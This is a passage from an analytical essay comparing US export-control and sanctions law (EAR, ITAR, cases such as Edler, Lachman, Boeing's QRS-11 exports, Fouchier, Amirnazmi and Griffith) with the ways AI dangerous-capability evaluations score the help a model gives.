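The other example was at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, where inspectors found a controlled machine tool in a workshop open to guest researchers. Its operations manual lay on a nearby cabinet. The institute replied that no foreign national from a country of concern had ever "used" the machine under BIS's definition. The Office of Inspector General answered that a visitor could obtain the technology by reading the manual, without touching the machine.

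In March 2005, BIS asked for comments on the inspectors' proposals, including the change from "and" to "or". It received 311 comments, from 88 academic institutions, 22 companies, 25 trade associations and others, including two foreign governments. Most of those who discussed the wording change opposed it, arguing that "or" would catch routine work by students and employees and create a great deal of paperwork. Academic commenters also defended the existing rule on principle, arguing that only the six activities together justified a licence.

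Neither side had good figures. Commenters pointed out that the inspectors had found no illegal transfers of controlled "use" technology to foreign nationals. But the commenters generally did not report how many of their own machines the change would affect, so the burden they predicted was hard to check. Some companies expected little difference because they already read the "and" in the definition as "or".

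In a Federal Register notice (2006), BIS kept the "and" in its definition of "use" technology, confirming that a release must involve all six activities to trigger a licence requirement. It reasoned that with "or" instead, merely operating a machine could require a licence, and the extra applications would bring no matching benefit to national security. BIS also explained that it required all six activities because together they would give a foreign national "enough knowledge to replicate or improve the performance capabilities" of the item.

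BIS traced this reasoning to the Cold War, when the United States and its allies feared that the Eastern Bloc would copy Western machines. The Task Force on Export of U.S. Technology, chaired by Fred Bucy, had likewise warned that without effective control of design and manufacturing know-how, "all other areas of control become moot". According to BIS, the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the Cold War definition of "use" unchanged.

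Much of the disagreement is about which harm the control should prevent. Knowing how to switch a machine on is not much help in copying it, so it makes sense to look for a fuller body of knowledge if the aim is to prevent copying. But knowing how to operate the machine may be all someone needs to make something dangerous with it. The inspectors' examples, a fermenter and a machine tool, fit this second concern better, and BIS's argument about copying does not really address them.

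The "all six" requirement is rather arbitrary, even as a rule against copying. A skilled engineer might learn enough from repairing and overhauling a machine to copy it, while a technician trained in all six activities might still be unable to. BIS cited no test of how much knowledge copying takes. The requirement is, however, what BIS called a "bright line rule", which exporters can apply without estimating anyone's abilities.

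The present regulations rely less on that line. In a note to its definition of "required", BIS lists "use" and then separately names operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, joined by "or". The note also allows for other terms in individual control list entries. Naming the activities separately would be pointless if "use" already covered each one on its own, so the wording fits the 2006 reading. An entry can therefore control information about a single activity, such as repair, by naming it, but an entry that names only "use" still requires all six.

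### "Directly related", and the Edler case

The ITAR describe the link between information and a weapon differently. In the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the categories for firearms, larger guns and ammunition each cover technical data "directly related" to the articles they describe. The general definition in the eCFR's *Technical data* joins the activities it covers with "or", so information about operating a weapon can count even if it doesn't help someone repair one.

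That definition also uses the word "required" but doesn't explain it. If the word has its everyday meaning, technologies A, B and C could count along with D and E, unless they were public or taught in ordinary engineering courses. The definition excludes basic marketing information about an article's function or purpose, and general descriptions of systems. It therefore covers unpublished instructions for building a radar but not a brochure about what the radar does.

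The leading court case on how direct the relation must be is *United States v. Edler Industries*, decided in 1978 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) gives the facts. Edler, an American aerospace firm, agreed to provide a French company with data and technical assistance for a tape-wrapping program. The State Department refused to license the exports. Edler sent the information anyway, some of it while its applications were pending and some after the refusal.

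A trial court convicted the company and Vernon Edler of exporting technical data without a licence. It fined the company $25,000 and gave Edler a two-year sentence, suspended on conditions that included ten weekends in custody, according to Judge Ely's opinion for the appeal court.

The appeal court ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the regulations too broadly. To avoid interfering with constitutionally protected speech, the appeal court limited the regulations to technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". It also required that an exporter of information with both peaceful and military uses know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intends the prohibited use.

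The word "significantly" makes this test different from the EAR's control on military aircraft know-how, which does not depend on significance. The two also treat shared know-how differently. D remains required technology under the EAR even if it also improves hearing aids. Under *Edler*, that double use would make the exporter's knowledge decisive, so a company with no reason to suspect a military purpose would not have committed the offence.

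The Department of Justice accepted the result in *Edler* but doubted that the court had stated the rule completely. It argued in a footnote that the French company's current intentions were relevant, but that the danger came from the technical capacity the exporter created abroad. A company with peaceful plans can change them later, and it will still have the know-how. Dangerous-capability evaluations rest on similar reasoning.

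In *Edler*, the exporter had agreed to help a particular foreign company. The department considered a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional, however, when the speaker had no connection to a foreign enterprise and merely had reason to believe that someone might take the information abroad and use it to make arms.

The State Department proposed to exempt information that no one intended, or could reasonably expect, to have direct application in making or repairing defense articles, and gave general mathematical and statistical information as its example. Under this approach, whether an application counts as direct depends partly on what the sender can foresee.

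### Models and training data

All of these tests assume that someone can say what a piece of information is for, which is difficult with AI. In an analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann asks when algorithms, training data and finished models count as "required". This is a separate question from whether a model's answers are controlled. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes technical data in the form of models, formulae and tables, so it could conceivably cover all three.

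Basic machine-learning algorithms are the easiest case. Brockmann expects that they will usually fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is controlled, because developers use them for so many purposes. They resemble A, B and C, which are used to make both the slow product and the fast one.

It is less clear when training data counts as controlled technology. Raw images don't enable much by themselves, but developers usually select, label and structure data before training a model, and Brockmann argues that these choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. In a hypothetical collection of ship photographs, labelling each warship's weak points would suggest much more about the data's purpose than sorting the photographs by colour. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes it easier to classify.

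Looking for intentions in this way is practical, but the definition sets a slightly different test. "Required" technology is responsible for a controlled performance or function, whatever its maker intended. A data set assembled for a military project might contribute nothing special to it, and the project might find exactly what it lacked in a general data set. Brockmann acknowledges something like the second problem. Products designed for many uses can still end up in sensitive military systems, and controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

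The idea of a "portion" is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. A company can remove the pages about D from a manual and send the rest, but developers can't divide a finished model so neatly, because training spreads what the model has learned across its weights, the numbers that determine its output. If such a model contained the equivalent of A to E along with a great deal about cooking and contract law, it would be hard to say which part was required technology.

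Governments don't apply the tests in the same way either. Brockmann recommends that they publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the "required" standard, and that they consider new list entries with technical parameters for particularly sensitive kinds of AI. A parameter would give exporters a threshold like the 400 MHz line, though someone would still have to choose a quantity that tracks the danger.

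### Marginal contribution and completeness

The "required" test depends on whether a technology separates a controlled product from an uncontrolled one, while the rule for "use" depends on whether the information covers all six activities. These tests partly resemble the two ways of scoring AI help, by step and by whole task. The table applies both tests and both scoring methods to product X, assuming that a manufacturer needs all five technologies to reach 400 MHz and that a grader gives each one equal credit.

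| Information provided | Contains "required" technology? | Complete set? | Step-level score | Whole task achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, to a beginner | No | No | 3 of 5 | No |
| D, to a company with A, B and C | Yes | No | 1 of 5 | No |
| A, B and C, to a company with D and E | No | No | 3 of 5 | Yes, if the company can use them |
| All five, to a beginner | Yes, D and E | Yes | 5 of 5 | Only if the beginner can use them |

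Step-level scoring gives the beginner with A, B and C a higher score than the company that receives D. The "required" test ranks them the other way because it counts only the piece peculiar to the controlled product and excludes the common groundwork, however much of it there is. A rubric could do the same only if its designers first decided which steps were peculiar to the dangerous project.

Active Site's laboratory trial shows how much that decision could matter. AI's help showed most clearly in cell culture, a routine technique in biology. Because harmless projects also depend on cell culture, a test modelled on "required" would probably exclude that help. But OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, who are the people most likely to lack routine techniques. Excluding such help would make more sense for a threshold about expert teams, which can be expected to have A, B and C already.

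The completeness rule is closer to whole-task scoring, because information covering five of the six activities counts for no more than information covering one. But BIS asks whether the information covers every activity, while a whole-task trial tests whether the person succeeds. A beginner might receive all five technologies and fail, and a company that already had D and E might succeed with the other three. BIS did not explain in 2006 whether a recipient's earlier knowledge counts towards the six activities.

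Neither export control rule addresses incorrect information. A manufacturer's manual is normally right, so regulators have had little reason to consider what happens if the instructions for D are wrong. Evaluators have to consider this all the time, because a model's answer can cover every step and still contain an error that stops the project.

BIS's defence of the completeness rule also depends on the factual claim that knowing all six activities is enough to copy or improve a machine. BIS gave no evidence about whether three or four might be enough. Researchers can investigate the equivalent question for AI with trials that record how far people get and whether they finish, as Active Site's did.

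## When a part, an unfinished item or a small share counts

Many entries on the Commerce Control List cover a machine and any components "specially designed" for it, so a part's status can depend on what its developers made it for. The EAR had no general definition of "specially designed" until 2013. The current definition starts with a broad "catch" that brings items in, followed by a set of "releases" that take some of them back out. The ITAR use a very similar definition.

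### A broad catch and six releases

The first step catches an item in either of two ways. An item counts if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the list entry. This closely resembles the test for know-how in the 400 MHz example. Parts, components, accessories, attachments and software also count if they are for use in or with a listed item. This second test is much wider and catches even a cup holder for a military aircraft.

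The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the narrower route with a garage door opener. One list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it to set off a charge. But it isn't specially designed for that purpose, because its developers gave it only the range and encoding that a garage door needs. To count, an item must have a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the controlled function. An evaluator who asks only whether a model's answer could be useful in a dangerous project is applying a broader test, which a garage door opener and many other household items would meet.

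The second step lets many parts, accessories and pieces of software out again. A part escapes if it meets any one of six conditions:

- The government has formally classified it outside the list, or under an entry that does not use the term "specially designed".
- It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similarly basic item, whatever its shape.
- It does the same job, equally well, as a part of an uncontrolled product that is or was in production, and any difference in form exists only to make it fit.
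- Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products.
- They developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- They developed it for uncontrolled products, or for a mixture of those and products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

(For the third and fourth conditions, a product controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons can usually stand in for an uncontrolled one.)

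The last three conditions depend on what the developers knew, and the exporter needs documents from the time to prove it, such as early designs, marketing plans or contracts. Without them the part stays controlled, even if the developers had general use in mind. Two identical buckles can therefore have a different status because only one company kept its documents, at least until an uncontrolled product containing the buckle goes into production.

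These releases make the EAR more lenient towards shared parts than towards shared know-how. A part that also goes into hearing aids will often be released from control, but know-how that also improves hearing aids can still be "required". This may be because a buyer can get a shared part by buying the harmless product, while shared know-how may still be secret. The release for shared parts is therefore a little like an evaluator's baseline, though nobody has to check whether a particular buyer could have found the part elsewhere.

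### The control panel in *Lachman*

Before the 2013 definition of "specially designed", the leading court case on the term concerned a control panel for a hot isostatic press, a machine that squeezes material evenly from all sides to make it denser. Some material treated this way is suitable for rocket components. In 1988, exporters needed a licence for a press with a chamber at least 5 inches across, and for controls specially designed for such a press.

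The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the facts of *United States v. Lachman* (2004) in the light most favourable to the government. In 1985, the defendants agreed to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987, the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. On the same day, Maurice Subilia, president of Fiber Materials, signed a letter promising that the panel and other subsystems would have added capacity for a larger vessel. The defendants shipped the small press and the panel in April 1988. Three years later, their engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

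The panel's design also suggested that its makers intended it for a larger press. The panel had controllers for five heating zones, although the small press had only two, and the defendants had ordered a switch that could disable the other three.

The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for the controlled press, and this panel could also run the small one. American delegates had given a similar reading in 1975, when they told a meeting of COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, that the term meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". A later opinion in the same case, Justia's *US v. Walter Lachman*, describes the note of that meeting as perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence.

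A jury convicted Subilia, Walter Lachman and two companies. The trial judge then acquitted them because he found the term too vague, but the appeal court reinstated the convictions. The appeal court gave no weight to officials' unpublished or informal statements about the term. Dictionaries supported both readings, so the court chose the one that better served the law's purpose. A panel that completes a controlled press can add to a country's military potential whether or not it also runs a harmless one. The court also thought an exclusive-use test would be easy to evade, since a company could design an item to have a permitted use as well.

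Under the court's definition, a device counts as specially designed only if its makers intended it to work with the controlled item and it is "in fact capable" of doing so, rather than capable only in theory.

This definition requires both intention and capability, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations mostly measure capability. Developers rarely build a model to help someone make a weapon, so a test that also required intention would clear nearly every model, including those that gave a great deal of help.

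The ruling did not settle how to classify parts with several uses. *Export Controls Update*, a law firm's note to exporters (Epstein, 2006), reported that BIS had not adopted the court's definition even informally. The 2013 definition then took a different approach, releasing parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. A panel like the one in *Lachman* might now qualify for release if its design papers showed both uses, although BIS could still require a licence because of the buyer's purpose. The release does not depend on how important the harmless use is, so the court's worry about dual-purpose design still partly applies.

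### Unfinished goods and files ready for a machine

An unfinished item can be controlled before it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770* covers forgings, castings and other unfinished products in the "600 series", the military items on the Commerce Department's control list. An unfinished product comes under the same entry as the finished one as soon as it is "clearly identifiable" as that item by its mechanical properties, material, geometry or function.

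A forging already in the shape of a landing-gear strut is probably an aircraft part, even if machinists still have to spend weeks drilling and finishing it. A plain block of aluminium doesn't become one just because a factory plans to make a part from it. The rule sets no percentage of completion, and it doesn't depend on how much work is left or whether the buyer has the tools to do it.

Under the rule for scrap, some munitions leave the State Department's control once crushing or cutting has made them useless "beyond the possibility of restoration to their original identity". Here the regulators consider what someone could still do with the object, which they don't do for a rough forging.

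A grader could use recognisability as the test and count a plan as soon as an expert could tell what it was for. This would catch dangerous projects early, and experts could probably apply it fairly consistently. But it would treat a hopeless plan the same as one that needed a single correction, so it could not replace a count of critical failures.

The EAR treat certain published computer files differently if a machine can use them directly. Published information normally falls outside the EAR, but files for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remain covered if someone posts them online in a format ready for a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. This exception was part of the January 2020 changes that moved many firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the move "does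 not deregulate" those firearms and that exporting them to any country still requires authorisation.

A drawing and a machine file may describe the same shape, but someone with only the drawing still has to work out how to make the part. With the file, they can leave much of that to the equipment. AI evaluators can similarly distinguish a model that explains how a program would work from one that supplies the program.

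The distinction between an explanation and a working program matters less in practice when a model can turn one into the other. If a user can get the explanation and then immediately ask for the program, an evaluation that scores only the form of the first answer could underestimate the help available.

### Shares by value

Under the EAR, a larger product often isn't controlled just because it contains a controlled part. According to Part 770, a ball bearing inside a machine "loses its identity as a bearing", and the exporter classifies the machine instead, though bearings sent along as spares keep their own classification. More generally, the licence for a machine also covers its built-in parts if they are normal components of it or were not built in to evade a licence requirement.

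Uncontrolled parts can also become a controlled item when assembled. A computer may need no licence, and a particular motion-control board may fall outside the list entry for such boards, yet together they can count as a controlled unit for guiding machine tools. Two harmless answers that become dangerous in combination are a close parallel. But an exporter can see the assembled unit, while an evaluator has to guess which answers a user will combine.

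For foreign products with American content, the EAR use a percentage known as the *de minimis* level, below which the content is too small to matter. A product made abroad generally falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a small group of countries under especially strict controls. The formula is

share = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product) × 100.

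Suppose a German company sells a measuring instrument for $50,000. It contains $20,000 of American parts, but only a $9,000 sensor would need a licence to go to the customer's country. Only the sensor counts, so the share is 9,000 ÷ 50,000, or 18 percent, and the instrument is outside the EAR for that sale. If the customer were in one of the strictly controlled countries, and all the American parts needed a licence to go there, the share would be 40 percent. The instrument would then be subject to the EAR, and the company would have to check whether it needed a licence.

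The calculation uses fair market prices, so the result can change even if the instrument doesn't. If competition pushed the instrument's price down to $35,000, the sensor's share would rise to almost 26 percent and the first sale would come under the EAR too, although the sensor would be no more useful to a weapons designer than before.

BIS doesn't set a percentage threshold for content it considers too sensitive. Most American "600 series" parts have no de minimis level in foreign products going to countries under a US arms embargo, so any amount counts. The same is true of certain encryption technology and some chip-making equipment. For mixtures containing some listed chemicals, the rules use percentages by weight, which have a clearer physical meaning than percentages of price.

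### A $2,000 sensor in a $60 million jet

The ITAR take a stricter approach, which exporters call the "see-through" rule. If a product contains an ITAR-controlled part, the whole product comes under the ITAR, even if it is otherwise commercial. Shipping Solutions, an export software company, explains that the rule keeps such products away from buyers who would take them apart to get the controlled part.

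The best-known dispute over this approach involved the QRS-11, an inch-wide motion sensor that cost less than $2,000. It was part of the Maverick missile's guidance system, and in 1993 the State Department determined that it had significant military utility. Boeing's airliners also carried it in a backup system that maintains an artificial horizon for the pilots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses*.

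Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 airliners containing the sensor without State Department licences. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) reports that 19 went to China, to which American law specifically prohibited exports of listed defense items. Boeing executives argued that an enemy had other ways to get the sensor than buying a $60 million jet and taking apart its flight box. The sensor accounted for about 0.003 percent of the jet's value.

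Boeing was arguing about what an evaluator would call the baseline, meaning what the buyer could have obtained without the jet. The see-through rule applied regardless of that baseline. Export Law Blog calls it absurd to require a licence for a commercial aircraft because of one cheap part. The requirement is easier to defend if the part is hard to buy separately and easy to remove.

Boeing kept exporting even after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department lacked jurisdiction. It eventually paid $15 million, accepted outside oversight and acknowledged the department's authority to decide which technologies were defense items. Goodrich and L-3 Communications settled related allegations for $7 million, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*. Boeing's penalty is a poor measure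 of how dangerous the sensor was, because the State Department also accused the company of false statements and "blatant disregard" for the department's authority.

By the time Boeing paid, the government had changed the rule in line with the company's view. A notice in the Federal Register (2004) put the sensor under the Commerce Department's control when it was part of a commercial standby instrument system, or of an aircraft with such a system. It also covered a loose sensor exported solely for installation in one. A notice in the Federal Register (2007) extended the exception to more civil aircraft systems. Identical sensors could therefore fall under different departments depending on what they were installed in or what the exporter planned to do with them.

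In a 2004 rule, however, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security excluded systems and aircraft containing the sensor from the de minimis provisions, so a foreign airliner would not have been exempt from the EAR just because the sensor was a tiny share of its price. These systems no longer appear by name in the list of exceptions to the de minimis rules.

Boeing's argument relied partly on how hard it was to remove the sensor, but anyone can copy one sentence from a ten-page answer. A percentage rule would therefore work badly for a model's answers, because surrounding a dangerous sentence with ten harmless pages would reduce its share of the answer without making it less useful. The see-through approach fits better, but it would flag the answer even if the same sentence appeared in every textbook. In that case, Boeing's point about alternatives would be valid.

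### Adding up small shipments

The EAR let exporters send low-value orders of some controlled goods to most countries without a licence, under an exception called LVS. The dollar limit varies by entry on the control list. *The LVS License Exception*, by the law firm Tucker Arensberg, gives an example with a limit of $5,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security forbids exporters from splitting or adjusting orders to get under the value limit. If the limit is $5,000, an exporter could not present an $8,000 order as two $4,000 orders. The exporter could send a $4,800 order in two shipments, because the whole order is already under the limit.

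Sales to one recipient under one list entry also may not exceed 12 times the limit in a calendar year, which would be $60,000 in this example. Sales that reach the same final recipient through several middlemen count towards the same total.

The ban on splitting requires someone to decide whether two orders are really one. Because the yearly cap requires no such judgment, it can stop an honest customer with many separate needs as well as a dishonest one. An AI developer that wanted to add up small pieces of help could similarly try to judge whether a series of requests belonged to one project, or keep a running total for each user. The total would be simpler in principle, but the developer would need to know when two accounts belonged to the same person and have a way to measure each piece of help.

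Even for goods, the exception adds up only items under the same list entry. An order can contain goods under several entries, each with its own limit. The exception is therefore a weaker precedent for projects that need many different things, where the combination may matter more than the amount of any one item.

### Why information is harder to count

The release for general-purpose parts would suit AI evaluations poorly. Developers make most leading models for general use, and evaluators test them because a general system may have dangerous abilities that nobody designed. A fixed list of trivial steps for evaluators to ignore, modeled on the release for screws and washers, is more plausible but could exclude help that beginners need. Beginners often lack routine laboratory skills, whereas almost any buyer can get a screw.

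A component of an answer is also harder to define than a physical part such as a sensor, which has clear boundaries and a part number. A grader can divide the same procedure into five steps or twenty. Active Site counted progress through 22 smaller steps in its laboratory trial, and another reasonable division would have produced a different count from the same work.

Answers are also hard to add up. Unlike a second sensor, a second copy of an explanation gives the reader nothing new. Two different explanations may help far more together than separately if each supplies what the other lacks. A running total could therefore overstate the help given to a user who kept asking the same question and understate the help given to one who asked two well-chosen questions.

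The EAR do consider the monetary value of information in one situation. When a foreign company mixes American technology with its own, the de minimis percentages apply to the value of the resulting technology. The company must first send BIS a one-time report explaining its valuation and wait 30 days in case BIS objects. The calculation for goods requires no such report, so regulators evidently expect the one for technology to need more checking.

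The de minimis calculation leaves out technology used to design or produce a foreign machine, because that technology does not count as "incorporated" in it. A machine built entirely from American designs, but without American parts or software, would therefore have a de minimis share of zero, though separate rules on the "direct products" of American technology may still cover it. The technology itself, however, keeps its American origin when someone abroad redraws or consults it, so new drawings based on it can remain under the EAR. An evaluation that treated a model's advice the way the de minimis calculation treats technology would have a serious gap, because the harm from the advice would come from what someone did with it.

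Market prices would not help much in valuing a model's answers either. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the model explains a tax form or corrects an expert's experiment. Where a service charges by the amount of text, a long, useless answer costs more than a short, valuable one.

The graders' estimate of working time saved in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams may be the closest equivalent to a price in current evaluations. It resembles a replacement cost, and BIS similarly lets exporters value content by its production cost when no market price is available. But the QRS-11 cost about the same to replace for an airline as for an air force, whereas the time needed to replace an explanation depends on who has to work it out. A beginner might need months for something that takes an expert an afternoon.

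## Public information and help tailored to one recipient

Export controls mostly don't cover explanations that anyone can read in a library, which are easy to replace. Using the library's books to help one particular person, perhaps by picking out the right page or noticing a mistake, is harder to classify.

### What counts as public

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* include subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open websites, and conferences that the interested public can generally attend.

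Information can be public even if nobody has read it. In *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), a set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS considered a doctoral thesis that its author wanted to send to a colleague overseas. The thesis is public if it is catalogued and on the open shelves of the university library, even if nobody has touched it for thirty years. If it is in a departmental filing cabinet, it isn't public, and the author might need a licence to send a copy abroad.

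Price also used to affect whether information counted as public. One of BIS's examples in 2011 was a technical handbook that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. BIS did not consider it public, because the price was above the cost of reproducing and distributing it. The current definition has no price test, so the same handbook might now qualify if anyone could buy it and share its contents.

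The EAR also exclude information on its way to publication. A researcher can send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign editor, reviewer or co-author, provided the researcher intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Oddly, a researcher may therefore need a licence to email an unpublished method to one foreign company but does not need one to post it where that company and all its competitors can read it.

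That looks backwards if the aim is to limit harm. It makes more sense as a way to keep the government out of publishing decisions, and as an admission that controls can't do much once information is public. BIS gave the second reason in its answer about patents, saying it was "impossible to impose export controls that deny access to the information". Neither reason depends on how much the information helps the reader.

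The ITAR's exclusion for the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* summarises it as covering information that is already published and generally accessible, including through open conferences in the United States, or that the government has authorised for public release. The university's *Publicly Available (EAR)* lists open conferences anywhere and information that "will be published". A talk at an open conference in Vienna could therefore put civilian technology outside the EAR, but a similar talk about a military item would not by itself put the information in the ITAR's public domain.

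Both sets of rules also exclude fundamental research, which roughly means research whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the EAR, whether research qualifies depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to. BIS explained in 2011 that a professor would probably not need a licence to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished university research on advanced ceramics. It added that the professor should assume the visitor would be "debriefed later about anything of potential military value".

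The terms of a research contract can affect whether the research counts as fundamental. It may still count if a company reviews its scientists' papers only to protect patents and its own confidential information, but not if the company might decide to keep the results secret. The ITAR's version of this exclusion covers research at accredited American universities. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain*, a university loses the exclusion if it accepts other restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access.

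An evaluator would learn very little about danger from these rules, because two laboratories could make the same discovery and only the one with the more secretive sponsor would need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague.

### A licence to publish: the H5N1 papers

European export rules have similar exemptions for public information and basic scientific research, but the Dutch government applied them much more strictly to one manuscript. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to publish research on the H5N1 bird flu virus in the American journal *Science*. The government required an export licence before the manuscript could go abroad, apparently the first such requirement in Europe.

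Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence in April 2012. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the Dutch parliament, reports that the decision took into account favourable advice from an American biosecurity board.

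Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. In September 2013, a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the ruling meant similar Dutch studies would need a permit in future. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, reasoning that the lower court should never have taken up the case because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence. The litigation therefore did not settle whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper.

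Under the EAR, the intention to publish would have been enough to exclude the manuscript from export controls. The Dutch government held that the information was not yet public and that sending it to the journal was an export. The Dutch approach lets officials consider the danger while they can still act on it. It also gives them a veto over scientific publication, which many scientists called censorship.

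The Fouchier case is less relevant to AI evaluations than it may seem, because his results were new, while much of the help that models give draws on material that has been public for years.

### Advice that uses only public sources

The ITAR have a separate rule for this kind of help. Under 22 CFR 124.1(a), an American must get the State Department's approval before providing a defense service, even if the work involves no controlled technical data. The rule gives the example of a service that relies entirely on information in the public domain.

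Suppose a public library has a manual for rebuilding the gearbox of a military truck. An American engineer can send a copy to a foreign company without a licence, because the manual is in the public domain. If the engineer spends a week helping the company's mechanics follow the manual, that is assistance in repairing a military item. It generally needs approval, even if the engineer tells them only what is in the manual.

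The approval is normally an agreement that must describe the assistance specifically, and the engineer must go back to the State Department before expanding the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service* also covers training foreign forces through informal instruction, correspondence courses and "information publications and media of all kinds".

Some exemptions depend on how advanced the help is. Training in basic operation and maintenance doesn't need an agreement if the same recipient lawfully received the equipment. More advanced maintenance training does, except for some allies. For NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden, a wider exemption covers repairs and overhauls of many items. It excludes modifications that improve performance but allows improvements to reliability. Work that doubles the time between breakdowns can therefore be exempt when work that adds a little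 speed isn't, even if the army receiving the help would value the reliability more.

The EAR treat advice differently. In its 2011 answers, BIS told a professor who wanted to consult for a foreign manufacturer that using personal knowledge abroad counts as exporting it. But the professor would need a licence only if that knowledge included technology that required one, and published information doesn't require a licence.

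BIS even considered services that find public information for a fee. It accepted that they can be expensive because of the value they add by "retrieving and organizing information in a useful way". The information stays outside the EAR all the same. So BIS recognised that customers will pay a lot for selection and organisation, and then ignored that value when deciding what to control. (The EAR can still restrict help because of its purpose, even when it uses only public information.)

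The ITAR rule is the closer precedent for partial help from AI models. Uplift depends on what a person manages to do, and a week with an engineer can change that even when the manual was always available. However, the ITAR rule applies regardless of how much the assistance achieves, so even advice that makes no difference to a repair needs approval.

### Standard products and "bespoke" ones

American courts have mostly drawn the line between general information and tailored help in sanctions cases. Sanctions law is separate from the EAR and the ITAR. Sanctions can prohibit almost all trade with a country, including services, so prosecutors don't have to show that a technology appears on a control list. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, largely under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

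Congress amended that law in 1988 to stop the government from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. OFAC read the exemption narrowly, excluding material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions" and anything intangible, such as a broadcast. In 1994 Congress overrode the exclusion of intangible material by extending the exemption to information in any format. It did not mention the exclusion of material not yet fully created, and OFAC kept that one.

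The federal appeals court decision in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (3d Cir. 2011) depended on that remaining exclusion. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold planning software called ChemPlan. It combined a partly public, partly proprietary database with a tool that let companies estimate a project's cost from their own figures. Iran's state petrochemical company bought a subscription for $64,000 in 1997 and agreed to pay $270,000 for another in 2008. Amirnazmi also signed preliminary agreements to provide technology for chemical plants in Iran.

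A jury convicted Amirnazmi of sanctions violations, bank fraud and making false statements, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years. On appeal, Amirnazmi argued that the exemption covered ChemPlan and that OFAC had no power to narrow it.

The appeals court upheld the convictions. It found OFAC's reading reasonable and explained that this reading distinguishes material "widely circulated in a standardized format" from "bespoke" material. A computer technician had testified that Amirnazmi's firm tailored each ChemPlan package to the customer's industry, and Amirnazmi had offered the Iranian company several ways to adapt the software to its needs.

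Whether the seller makes something for this buyer that would not otherwise exist seems to matter more than whether the material existed at the time of the sale. OFAC's rule, for example, lets people pay in advance for subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though nobody has written the later issues yet.

The trial judge had also relied on customers' ability to enter their own data and get customised reports. This is a much weaker sign of tailoring, because a mass-market spreadsheet program also gives every user different results, and it would be strange to call it bespoke. The appeal court put more weight on what Amirnazmi had done for particular customers, but it didn't say whether a standard program that produced customised answers would be exempt.

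*Amirnazmi* is also an imperfect test of help that draws only on public facts, because some of ChemPlan's data was proprietary. In June 2008, Amirnazmi called OFAC to ask whether it would be legal to gather public documents on a website. The court noted that he did not mention ChemPlan's calculations. Doing calculations for a customer is a different kind of help from collecting documents.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also used the conviction as grounds for its *Order Denying Export Privileges*, which barred Amirnazmi from taking part in exports under the EAR.

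### A talk in Pyongyang

The prosecution of Virgil Griffith came closer to testing whether sharing only public information can be a crime. Griffith was a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In April 2019, he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea, although the State Department had refused him permission to go. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea in violation of sanctions.

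Griffith said the talk covered very basic material that anyone could find with a Google search. He argued that public information was exempt even if a speaker adapted it to the audience. The government replied that he had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions.

In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith* (2021), Judge Castel of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the charge. He quoted *Amirnazmi*'s distinction between standardised and bespoke material but did not decide which kind Griffith's talk was, because the parties disputed the facts and a jury would have to settle them. He ruled that a service can be any useful labour or human effort, paid or unpaid. To win at trial, the government would have had to prove that the conspirators planned to do "more than providing preexisting information".

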